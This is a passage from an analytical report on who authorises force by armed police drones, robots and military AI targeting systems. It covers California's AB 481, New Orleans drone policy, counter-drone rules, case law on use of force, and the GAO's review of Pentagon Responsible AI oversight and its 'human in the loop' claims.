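The public could follow this argument because of a state law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), or AB 481. It requires police in California to get their governing body's approval for a "military equipment use policy", by ordinance and at a public meeting. Military equipment includes remotely piloted ground and aerial vehicles, armed or not, so an ordinary camera drone needs a policy too. Departments had to seek approval by 1 May 2022 for equipment they already had.

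A policy must describe each type of equipment, including its quantity, capabilities and cost. It must also state the authorised uses, the legal and procedural rules for each, the training operators need, who oversees compliance, and how the public can complain. According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, the department must report each year how it used the equipment, what complaints it received, and any violations its audits found.

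AB 481 lets elected politicians decide whether to allow armed robots, and it makes the decision public. It doesn't expressly require a department's policy to state the rank of the officer who may order lethal force. A department could include that rank in its procedural rules, as San Francisco's police did in their public statement, but a vaguer policy might still satisfy the law. Even so, a Californian police chief who wanted to repeat Brown's improvisation would have to consider whether an ordinance allowed it.

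### Drones that arrive before officers

Many police forces now send a drone to an emergency call before officers can get there, a practice called "drone as first responder". The drone waits in a docking station, often on a roof, and a pilot elsewhere watches its video. Such drones can typically take off, fly to an address and keep a camera on a moving person with little steering. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) treats first response and the use of force as separate functions of police robots. A drone can be highly automated as a first responder and have no role in the use of force.

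A June 2026 version of the New Orleans Police Department's drone manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), calls the department's first-responder drones "semi-autonomous". Since the drones carry cameras and not weapons, the word presumably refers to how they fly, unlike in Directive 3000.09. The manual also gives the pilot "final authority" over the operation and safety of the flight, not over force.

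Under this manual, first-responder flights do not need a supervisor's approval, although other drone missions do. The city has in effect given standing permission to fly to a scene and observe. The pilot must radio hazards and suspects' locations to the officers on their way, so even an unarmed drone can affect how much force those officers use. For example, they will arrive expecting a pistol if the pilot mistakes a phone for one.

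### Proposals to arm drones

In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the weapons maker Axon proposed drones that would fire Tasers, its electric-shock weapons. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, published a video of drones stored in school ceilings in cases that resembled smoke detectors. Barrett (2022) reported in Fortune that a trained pilot would operate them remotely. As described, software would not decide whom to shock, but the video could not show how well a remote pilot would tell an attacker from a teacher holding a confiscated gun.

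A few weeks earlier, most members of Axon's AI ethics board had advised against even a pilot study of Taser drones. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had spent more than a year on the idea but had never considered it as an answer to mass shootings. After Smith's announcement, board members resigned and Axon paused the project. Axon may not have abandoned the idea. Quartr's summary of an investor talk, *Axon Enterprise (AXON) TD Cowen's 54th Annual Technology, Media & Telecom Conference* (2026), again lists Taser drones among the company's concepts, though this is weak evidence of a product.

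Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to test its drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. EFF says the drones are designed to distract an attacker, crash into him or fire irritants at him. The group objects that demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shoots at a drone may hit people fleeing behind it. EFF doesn't say whether a company employee, a school official or a police officer would decide to fire.

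Some manufacturers have voluntarily restricted weapons on their products, but they can reverse those policies. Skydio, which supplies many American police forces, wrote in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones. In a June 2026 interview, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that it was not Skydio's place to tell users what they could do. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict its customers, which goes somewhat further than the interview because Bry was asked about the military.

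Written rules on arming police drones can change quickly, as they did in New Orleans. The police department's 2024 manual banned weapons on drones. The version dated 21 June 2026 allowed them with the police superintendent's written approval. Three days later, the city council voted 4–3 to fund more first-responder drones, which police told the council would be unarmed. By 1 July, a new version of the manual banned weapons and hazardous materials again. 404 Media reported the changes in *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. The police told 404 Media that the June text was a draft and that they would not arm drones. The June text has a revision date on its title page but is not marked there as a draft, and the department did not explain how it came to publish it.

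The June clause would have let the superintendent approve the weapon, but it didn't specify who could fire it or at whom. Pentagon approvals also leave this out, but the military has a large body of targeting rules to cover it. The New Orleans clause had nothing comparable for drones. The council's worries later shifted to surveillance. After the police published flight data at the end of August, Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026) reported that campaigners wanted the programme suspended, while Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick defended it.

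### Laws on armed police drones

Ohio's House Bill 251, which Police1 covered in July in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026), bans police drones with lethal weapons. North Dakota passed a similar ban in 2015. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, EFF, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. But a ban on lethal weapons does not rule out Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets, the weapons that companies now propose for drones.

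A New York state bill would stop civilians from arming robots but exempt the police, while a Montana proposal would also restrict the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In 2021, two New York City Council members proposed a bill to forbid the city's police from using armed robots, or from using any robot in a way likely to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model. The ban on using any robot in a way likely to kill would have covered the Dallas robot, which was not built as a weapon.

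Federal law may be the larger obstacle. Since 2018 it has prohibited flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. The term covers anything that can readily cause death or serious injury, which clearly includes a rifle but may not include pepper spray. A bill in Congress would have the FAA test "non-lethal" police drones. The National Police Association (2026), which supports the bill, says these would carry only devices such as cameras and sensors. Police already fly drones with cameras, so the bill's effect would depend on how it defines "non-lethal".

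### Police powers against drones

American police have gained the power to use force against other people's drones. Before the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025, a local officer who jammed or shot down a drone could break federal laws on aircraft, hacking and intercepted communications. The Act lifted those barriers for trained state and local officers, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security issued detailed rules on 1 July 2026, during the football World Cup. By 20 June, the authorities had counted more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the tournament's American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

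The rules separate permission for an operation from the decision to disable a particular drone. A senior official signs a plan for each event, but a prison or another site with a continuing problem can have a standing plan for up to 365 days. Before anyone jams, seizes or destroys a drone, trained staff close to the situation must determine in real time that it poses a credible threat. Under the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124*, a pattern of past flights is not enough by itself. If drones have dropped drugs into a prison yard every Friday night, guards can consider that, but they also need a current sign, such as a new detection there at the usual hour.

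The response must be proportionate and use the least disruptive means that will work. If time permits, police should warn the drone's pilot first. They must not act if falling debris or lost communications would endanger the public more than the drone does. A certified operator must give the command personally, not just supervise an uncertified colleague who gives it. This requirement seems to rule out a jammer that attacks drones automatically. The official who approved the operation must not also act as its operator.

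This is stricter than US military policy in one respect. Under the local-defence exemption in Directive 3000.09, a supervised autonomous weapon may shoot down drones attacking a base, while police protecting a stadium from the same model of drone need a person to give each command.

Few officers could use the new power at first. The FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the federal communications regulator to reconsider four supporting decisions, partly because of how they treat jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

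### How far police can authorise force in advance

Police can rarely authorise force in advance the way a military commander does, because they usually have to justify force against a particular person in the circumstances the officer faces. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) requires force to be reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) forbids killing a fleeing suspect unless the officer has probable cause to believe that the person poses a serious threat, and belonging to a category such as "burglar" is not enough to establish that.

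During a 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, the FBI gave its snipers something close to a commander's morning permission. Under special rules, they could and should shoot any armed man they saw outside a cabin. The rules defined targets by class and place, and did not require an immediate threat. A sniper firing at a man running into the cabin killed Vicki Weaver, who was standing behind the door. In *Harris v. Roderick* (1997), a federal appeals court held that such rules violated the Constitution.

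Whether a shooting was lawful can also depend on what happened before it. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting as well as the seconds in which the officer felt threatened. The European Court of Human Rights has looked further back, to how an operation was planned. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), it accepted that soldiers who shot three IRA members in Gibraltar had honestly believed they had to, but found that the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly enough to breach the right to life. Earlier decisions can therefore make force unlawful even if the person who fired acted in good faith.

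Police sometimes authorize force in advance. A commander may tell a sniper to fire if a hostage-taker raises his gun, but this permission concerns one known person, and the sniper still has to judge whether the condition has been met. A handler who sends a dog into a dark warehouse may not know whom it will bite, and tear gas affects everyone in a crowd, including people who have done nothing. The uses of dogs and tear gas come closest to a military commander's advance permission, though courts can still examine whether the circumstances justified them.

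The contrast with war is also limited because military targeting sometimes depends on a person's conduct. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, but they may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities, so soldiers must again judge what a particular person is doing.

A remote weapon could make that judgement worse or better. The Policing Project warns that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. But a pilot who is in no danger can wait longer, and has less excuse for firing early. There is little evidence for either effect, because police have so rarely used armed robots. If a school let a drone shock anyone its software classified as armed, however, no pilot would decide whether to wait, and the first armed person the drone found might be a police officer. The school's order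 would be much like the one the FBI gave at Ruby Ridge, though the weapon would be less likely to kill.

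## Why public sources often leave supervision unstated

The wording of the FBI's Ruby Ridge rules is public because people died there, and investigators, a Senate subcommittee and a federal court then examined the order. Few orders on the use of force receive such scrutiny. Public sources usually describe a system's software and offer a general assurance that people stay in charge, without specifying which officer may act on its output.

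Public sources sometimes don't say how a system is supervised because the information is classified, because nobody wrote it down, or because nobody has decided. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the omission alone, but a court or legislature can force an agency to release a document only if it exists.

### Classified rules and unpublished doctrine

Armed forces classify most of their rules of engagement. In the US standing rules of 2005, which are typical, most of the annexes on particular kinds of operation are secret. The Army's handbook for military lawyers reprints the unclassified part, which covers self-defence. If an enemy learned that only a general may approve a strike inside a town, it would put its launchers in towns and expect approval to be slow. An outsider needs the same rule to find out who authorised a strike, so the documents that reveal most about authority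 are among those that armed forces have the best reasons to keep secret.

That argument doesn't cover the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, because the text is unclassified. NDTV reports that the previous revision dates from September 2024 and that earlier editions appeared online, sometimes after freedom of information requests. The only public edition is from 2018, so a lawyer who quotes it is quoting procedures at least two revisions old. In the comments NDTV carried, a Joint Staff spokesperson called the latest changes "significant" but gave no reason for keeping them from the public.

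Independent audits are also reviewed before release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually gives the Pentagon 30 days to comment on a draft. If a report may contain classified or other controlled information, GAO asks the Pentagon to identify that information. This is reasonable, but readers of the public version can't always tell whether anything is missing.

### Arrangements that vary

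Supervision that changes with the mission is impossible to describe in one sentence. A Phalanx crew can move from manual to automatic mode during a single watch, and New Orleans police changed their written rule on armed drones twice in about a week.

The Pentagon also leaves much of its AI policy to its components, meaning the armed services and defence agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and the components carry it out. Under a 2023 strategy, they are to do so according to "self-assessed maturity levels, mission parameters, and pertinent laws". A spokesperson explaining how the US military supervises AI would therefore have to specify the service, the system and the date, and it is much easier to give a general answer that is true of all of them.

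### Makers and trade secrets

Manufacturers describe what their weapons do because that is what they sell. An army choosing between two guns compares their range and speed, and already has its own officers to decide when to fire. The makers of Phalanx and the SGR-A1 therefore had little commercial reason to discuss who orders them to fire.

Official documents also often describe what a system does without saying who supervises it. In its October review, GAO writes that Maven "automatically detects, identifies, characterizes, extracts, and attributes features and objects" in images and video, which helps commands find things and direct analysts to unusual activity. GAO was giving an example of AI, so it had no need to explain who can order a strike. Someone could read many such descriptions and learn Maven's functions in detail without learning who holds that authority.

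Companies also keep parts of their products secret, even from customers. In the Bridges case, the maker of South Wales Police's facial recognition software cited commercial confidentiality in declining to reveal the details that experts needed to test it for bias. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about possible bias in the software, which it had never tried to do. Evidence was therefore missing partly because the company withheld it and partly because the police had not asked anyone to produce it.

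The US Air Force seems to have a similar problem, since it cannot publish information that its suppliers have not given it. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the GAO review, reports an Air Force respondent's complaint that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models.

Police can also rely on exemptions in disclosure laws. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as investigative techniques whose release could help people evade the law. State disclosure laws, which cover local police, have their own exemptions. In Texas, police may withhold records of an investigation that ends without a conviction, as nearly all do when police kill the suspect. This exemption could apply to the Dallas robot killing, in which the authorities withheld the negotiation transcripts.

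### Records that nobody kept

At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing described the US military's limited ability to trace AI's part in harm to civilians. Gaps in the military's records may explain this. If a strike log has no field for the software that suggested the target, a freedom of information request cannot retrieve that information from the log. A record may also exist where the people who need it won't look, like the analyst's 2019 note that officials described in the Minab case.

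GAO has found several gaps in what the Pentagon knows about its own AI. In 2022, GAO found no guidance that clearly defined the components' roles in AI, so the department had no settled answer to give an outsider who asked who did what. In 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. Officials planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 they had given GAO no further update. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that Pentagon policy did not require staff to collect lessons from the department's AI purchases.

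Even the number of Pentagon AI projects is uncertain. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 but told GAO auditors that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt from the rule requiring other federal agencies to submit an inventory of their AI.

The civilian inventories suggest that a duty to publish would help but wouldn't fill every gap. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* describes a 2023 audit in which only five of the 20 agencies that submitted inventories had given comprehensive information on every use. Agencies had reported about 1,200 uses and published about 888. They could lawfully withhold sensitive uses, which may explain much of that difference. It doesn't explain why the government's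 combined list showed 33 NASA uses when NASA had made 375 public. Agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs had written their own answers to one question because none of the choices fitted and the form had no box for "other".

An outsider can sometimes work out which kind of gap it is.

| What an outsider finds | What it suggests | Example |
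|---|---|---|
| A heading with the text removed | Someone recorded the answer and withheld it | The Vincennes report's section on combat systems doctrine |
| Released records that never mention the matter | Probably nobody had considered it | Dallas police training records, which contain nothing about arming a robot |
| A responsible official who doesn't know | Nobody has decided, or somebody else has | Three officials in GAO's October review |
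| A total that officials expect to be too low | The records are incomplete | The Pentagon's 378 uses of AI |
| A refusal to confirm or deny that a record exists | Nothing either way | The CIA's reply in the 1970s about its salvage ship, the Glomar Explorer |

### Undefined words

Readers also lose information when writers use familiar terms without defining them. The April doctrine describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". In ordinary military usage, the phrase means that the system can't engage until a person acts. Under the doctrine's wording, a commander who switches on a missile battery at 6:00 has arguably initiated whatever it does at 10:40. In ordinary usage, that battery would be "out of the loop" if nobody could intervene.

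Journalists' summaries can add their own interpretation. The Bloomberg story that NDTV carried describes the doctrine as the clearest sign yet of a Pentagon focus on "removing humans from life-and-death decisions". According to the passages it quotes, software will initiate actions under human monitoring, and the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The reporters' interpretation is possible, but the quoted words are less definite, and the "actions" need not be strikes.

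The same word can also mean different things in different institutions. British Transport Police promise that a human will always make "the decision to engage". They use "engage" to mean walking up to someone and talking, while a missile battery crew uses it to mean firing.

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The department's January 2026 strategy added to the approach's six tenets from 2021. According to GAO, the strategy made clear that Responsible AI also means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An official who says a project follows Responsible AI might therefore mean that engineers tested it thoroughly, or that the supplier imposed no restrictions on its use.

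### The October 2026 review

A Senate committee asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon was putting Responsible AI into practice. GAO surveyed ten components, including each of the armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, EconoTimes reports, and the project descriptions were current to March 2026.

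Seven officials told GAO that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. They might not have known because the project was at an early stage and nobody had decided, or because another office was responsible for monitoring. GAO's question doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves secrecy, since the officials were answering a government auditor.

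Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use and four said theirs had not, but the six teams may have looked harder. Four officials said their requirements did not align with the tenets, by which they meant that no requirement matched them, according to EconoTimes. Their projects may have had no requirements for things like oversight, but also none that conflicted with it.

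GAO also examined the headquarters staff meant to help such projects. By February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and CDAO officials thought it was unlikely to fill more while their office was reorganising. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. A working council meant to share solutions between components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that cooperation could have eased. According to Bot Mutiny, Air Force officials who were building their own oversight system had trouble finding out what other components did.

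The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a general case for speed in a January speech, calling the Pentagon's slow staffing and committee cycles unacceptable and saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some projects, but to judge a particular one he would need monitoring to show how often it fails.

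The review is good evidence that the Pentagon's central oversight of AI is thinly staffed and unfinished, but weak evidence of how common each problem is. GAO did not pick the ten projects at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, finding a problem in three would be compatible with a true share of projects anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The review also does not show how anyone supervised a particular strike. The survey closed more than six months before the United States attacked Iran. The empty posts are for headquarters staff, so filling them would not add anyone at a targeting console. "Monitoring" in the survey means watching a system's outputs over time, for example to notice that a classifier has become less accurate. A project could lack such monitoring and still have an officer approve every strike, while a closely monitored system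 might fire without human approval. Without monitoring, people investigating a mistaken strike would have no earlier record of how often the software had been wrong.

### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine in June 2026, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, using the most current and accurate information possible. NDTV published the full reply.

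The official claims that people take part in a class of important decisions, that software doesn't choose or hit targets by itself, and that commanders are in charge throughout. The second claim is the most useful because evidence could disprove it. One case of a department AI system choosing and destroying a vehicle that no person had selected would be enough. The claim is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which the Navy describes as engaging missiles automatically. Perhaps the official didn't count a radar-guided gun from 1980 as AI, or regarded the crew's choice of mode as the human decision.

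The claim about critical decisions is much harder to test.

| What the statement leaves open | Answers that would all be consistent with it |
|---|---|
| Which decisions are critical | Launching a missile; approving a target list; choosing the score at which a vehicle becomes a target |
| Which person is in the loop | A general; an operator; an analyst who can't order a strike |
| What that person knows | Fresh video of the target; a label and a map reference |
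| How long the person has | An hour; two seconds |
| What power the person has to stop the attack | A right to refuse and a working abort command; a right to refuse, but only before launch |

The statement could be accurate and consistent with what officials have said about Minab. If a person approved the school as a target from an out-of-date entry, a human was in the loop for a critical decision, but the "most current and accurate" picture available to that person was wrong.

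On the same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a new network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". His assurance is better because he gave his name and referred to every targeting decision, not only critical ones. But he didn't specify whose judgment he meant, or whether that person would judge each target or a whole class of them. Both officials were speaking for the entire department, so it would be unfair to expect them to list who was on duty. Their statements are evidence of what the Pentagon wants people to believe its policy is, but finding out what happened on a given night requires a different source.

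### Questions to ask of a source

The same gaps recur in brochures, policies and news reports, so one set of questions works for most of them.

1. Which functions does the system perform, in which version and mode?
2. Who may order, permit, refuse or stop force, by rank or office?
3. Does that person decide about each target, or about a class of targets beforehand?
4. What can the person see apart from the system's recommendation?
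5. How much time does the person have, and how many other cases?
6. What happens if the person does nothing?
7. How does the writer know, and does the answer describe a rule, a capability or an event?
8. If an answer is missing, has someone withheld it, or did nobody record or decide it?

Few sources answer more than three or four of these questions, but one good answer can make a source valuable. The Navy's fact file on Phalanx answers the first question well. The Vincennes report answers nearly all of them for a single engagement, because investigators had the ship's recordings and could question its crew. The sixth question is often the quickest way to clarify vague language. If a spokesperson says that operators "supervise" a missile battery, it helps to ask whether the missile launches when the operator leaves the desk.

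### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that an enemy could use in the next battle. An enemy that knew one operator had ten seconds to veto each strike could send thirty decoys at once. If it knew that a battery ignored any object scoring below 0.9 as a target, it could cover its launchers with enough timber to lower their score to 0.8. Disclosure may also discourage record-keeping, because analysts who expect every doubt to appear in a newspaper may stop writing doubts down. Later investigators would then have less evidence.

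Outsiders can't tell a secret rule from a missing one, so when they are told that the details are classified, they have to trust that the details exist. Some legislators are uneasy even though they can inspect secret documents in private. In a letter of 21 September 2026, quoted by Military Times, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons voiced concern that agencies had put speed and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". Representative Don Bacon, a Republican and former Air Force general, said in 2025 that the Pentagon often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Classification can't fully explain why supervision is left unstated if people entitled to classified briefings have the same doubts.

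Some institutions already publish a good deal. London's police announce their facial recognition deployments and disclose the match threshold, and alerts still led to 825 arrests in six months. Wanted people are less organised than an army, so this doesn't prove a military could be as open. But the Israeli army, during a war, published the sequence of offices that must approve a target. California's AB 481 requires police to publicly describe their equipment and its authorised uses, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a public report by its senior officers for responsible AI.

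The Pentagon could publish several things with little risk to tactics:

- the current targeting doctrine, which is already unclassified, with definitions of terms such as "human in the loop"
- which office normally approves a strike on a target that software has recommended, leaving out local exceptions
- yearly totals of autonomous weapons that passed the senior reviews, received waivers or counted as exempt
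- whether strike logs record the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the time between them, and how long the logs survive
- the share of recommendations that reviewers refused in a past campaign, and how many of a checked sample were wrong

The last item needs the most care. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without the check on errors, and exact refusal rates or review times might help an enemy estimate how many false targets would overwhelm the staff. The department could round the numbers and publish them after a campaign ended. A statement two years later that reviewers had typically spent "less than a minute" on each target would be of little use to an enemy, since the staff and software would have changed, but it would still answer the question about review time that the army and the anonymous officers left unresolved in the dispute over Lavender.
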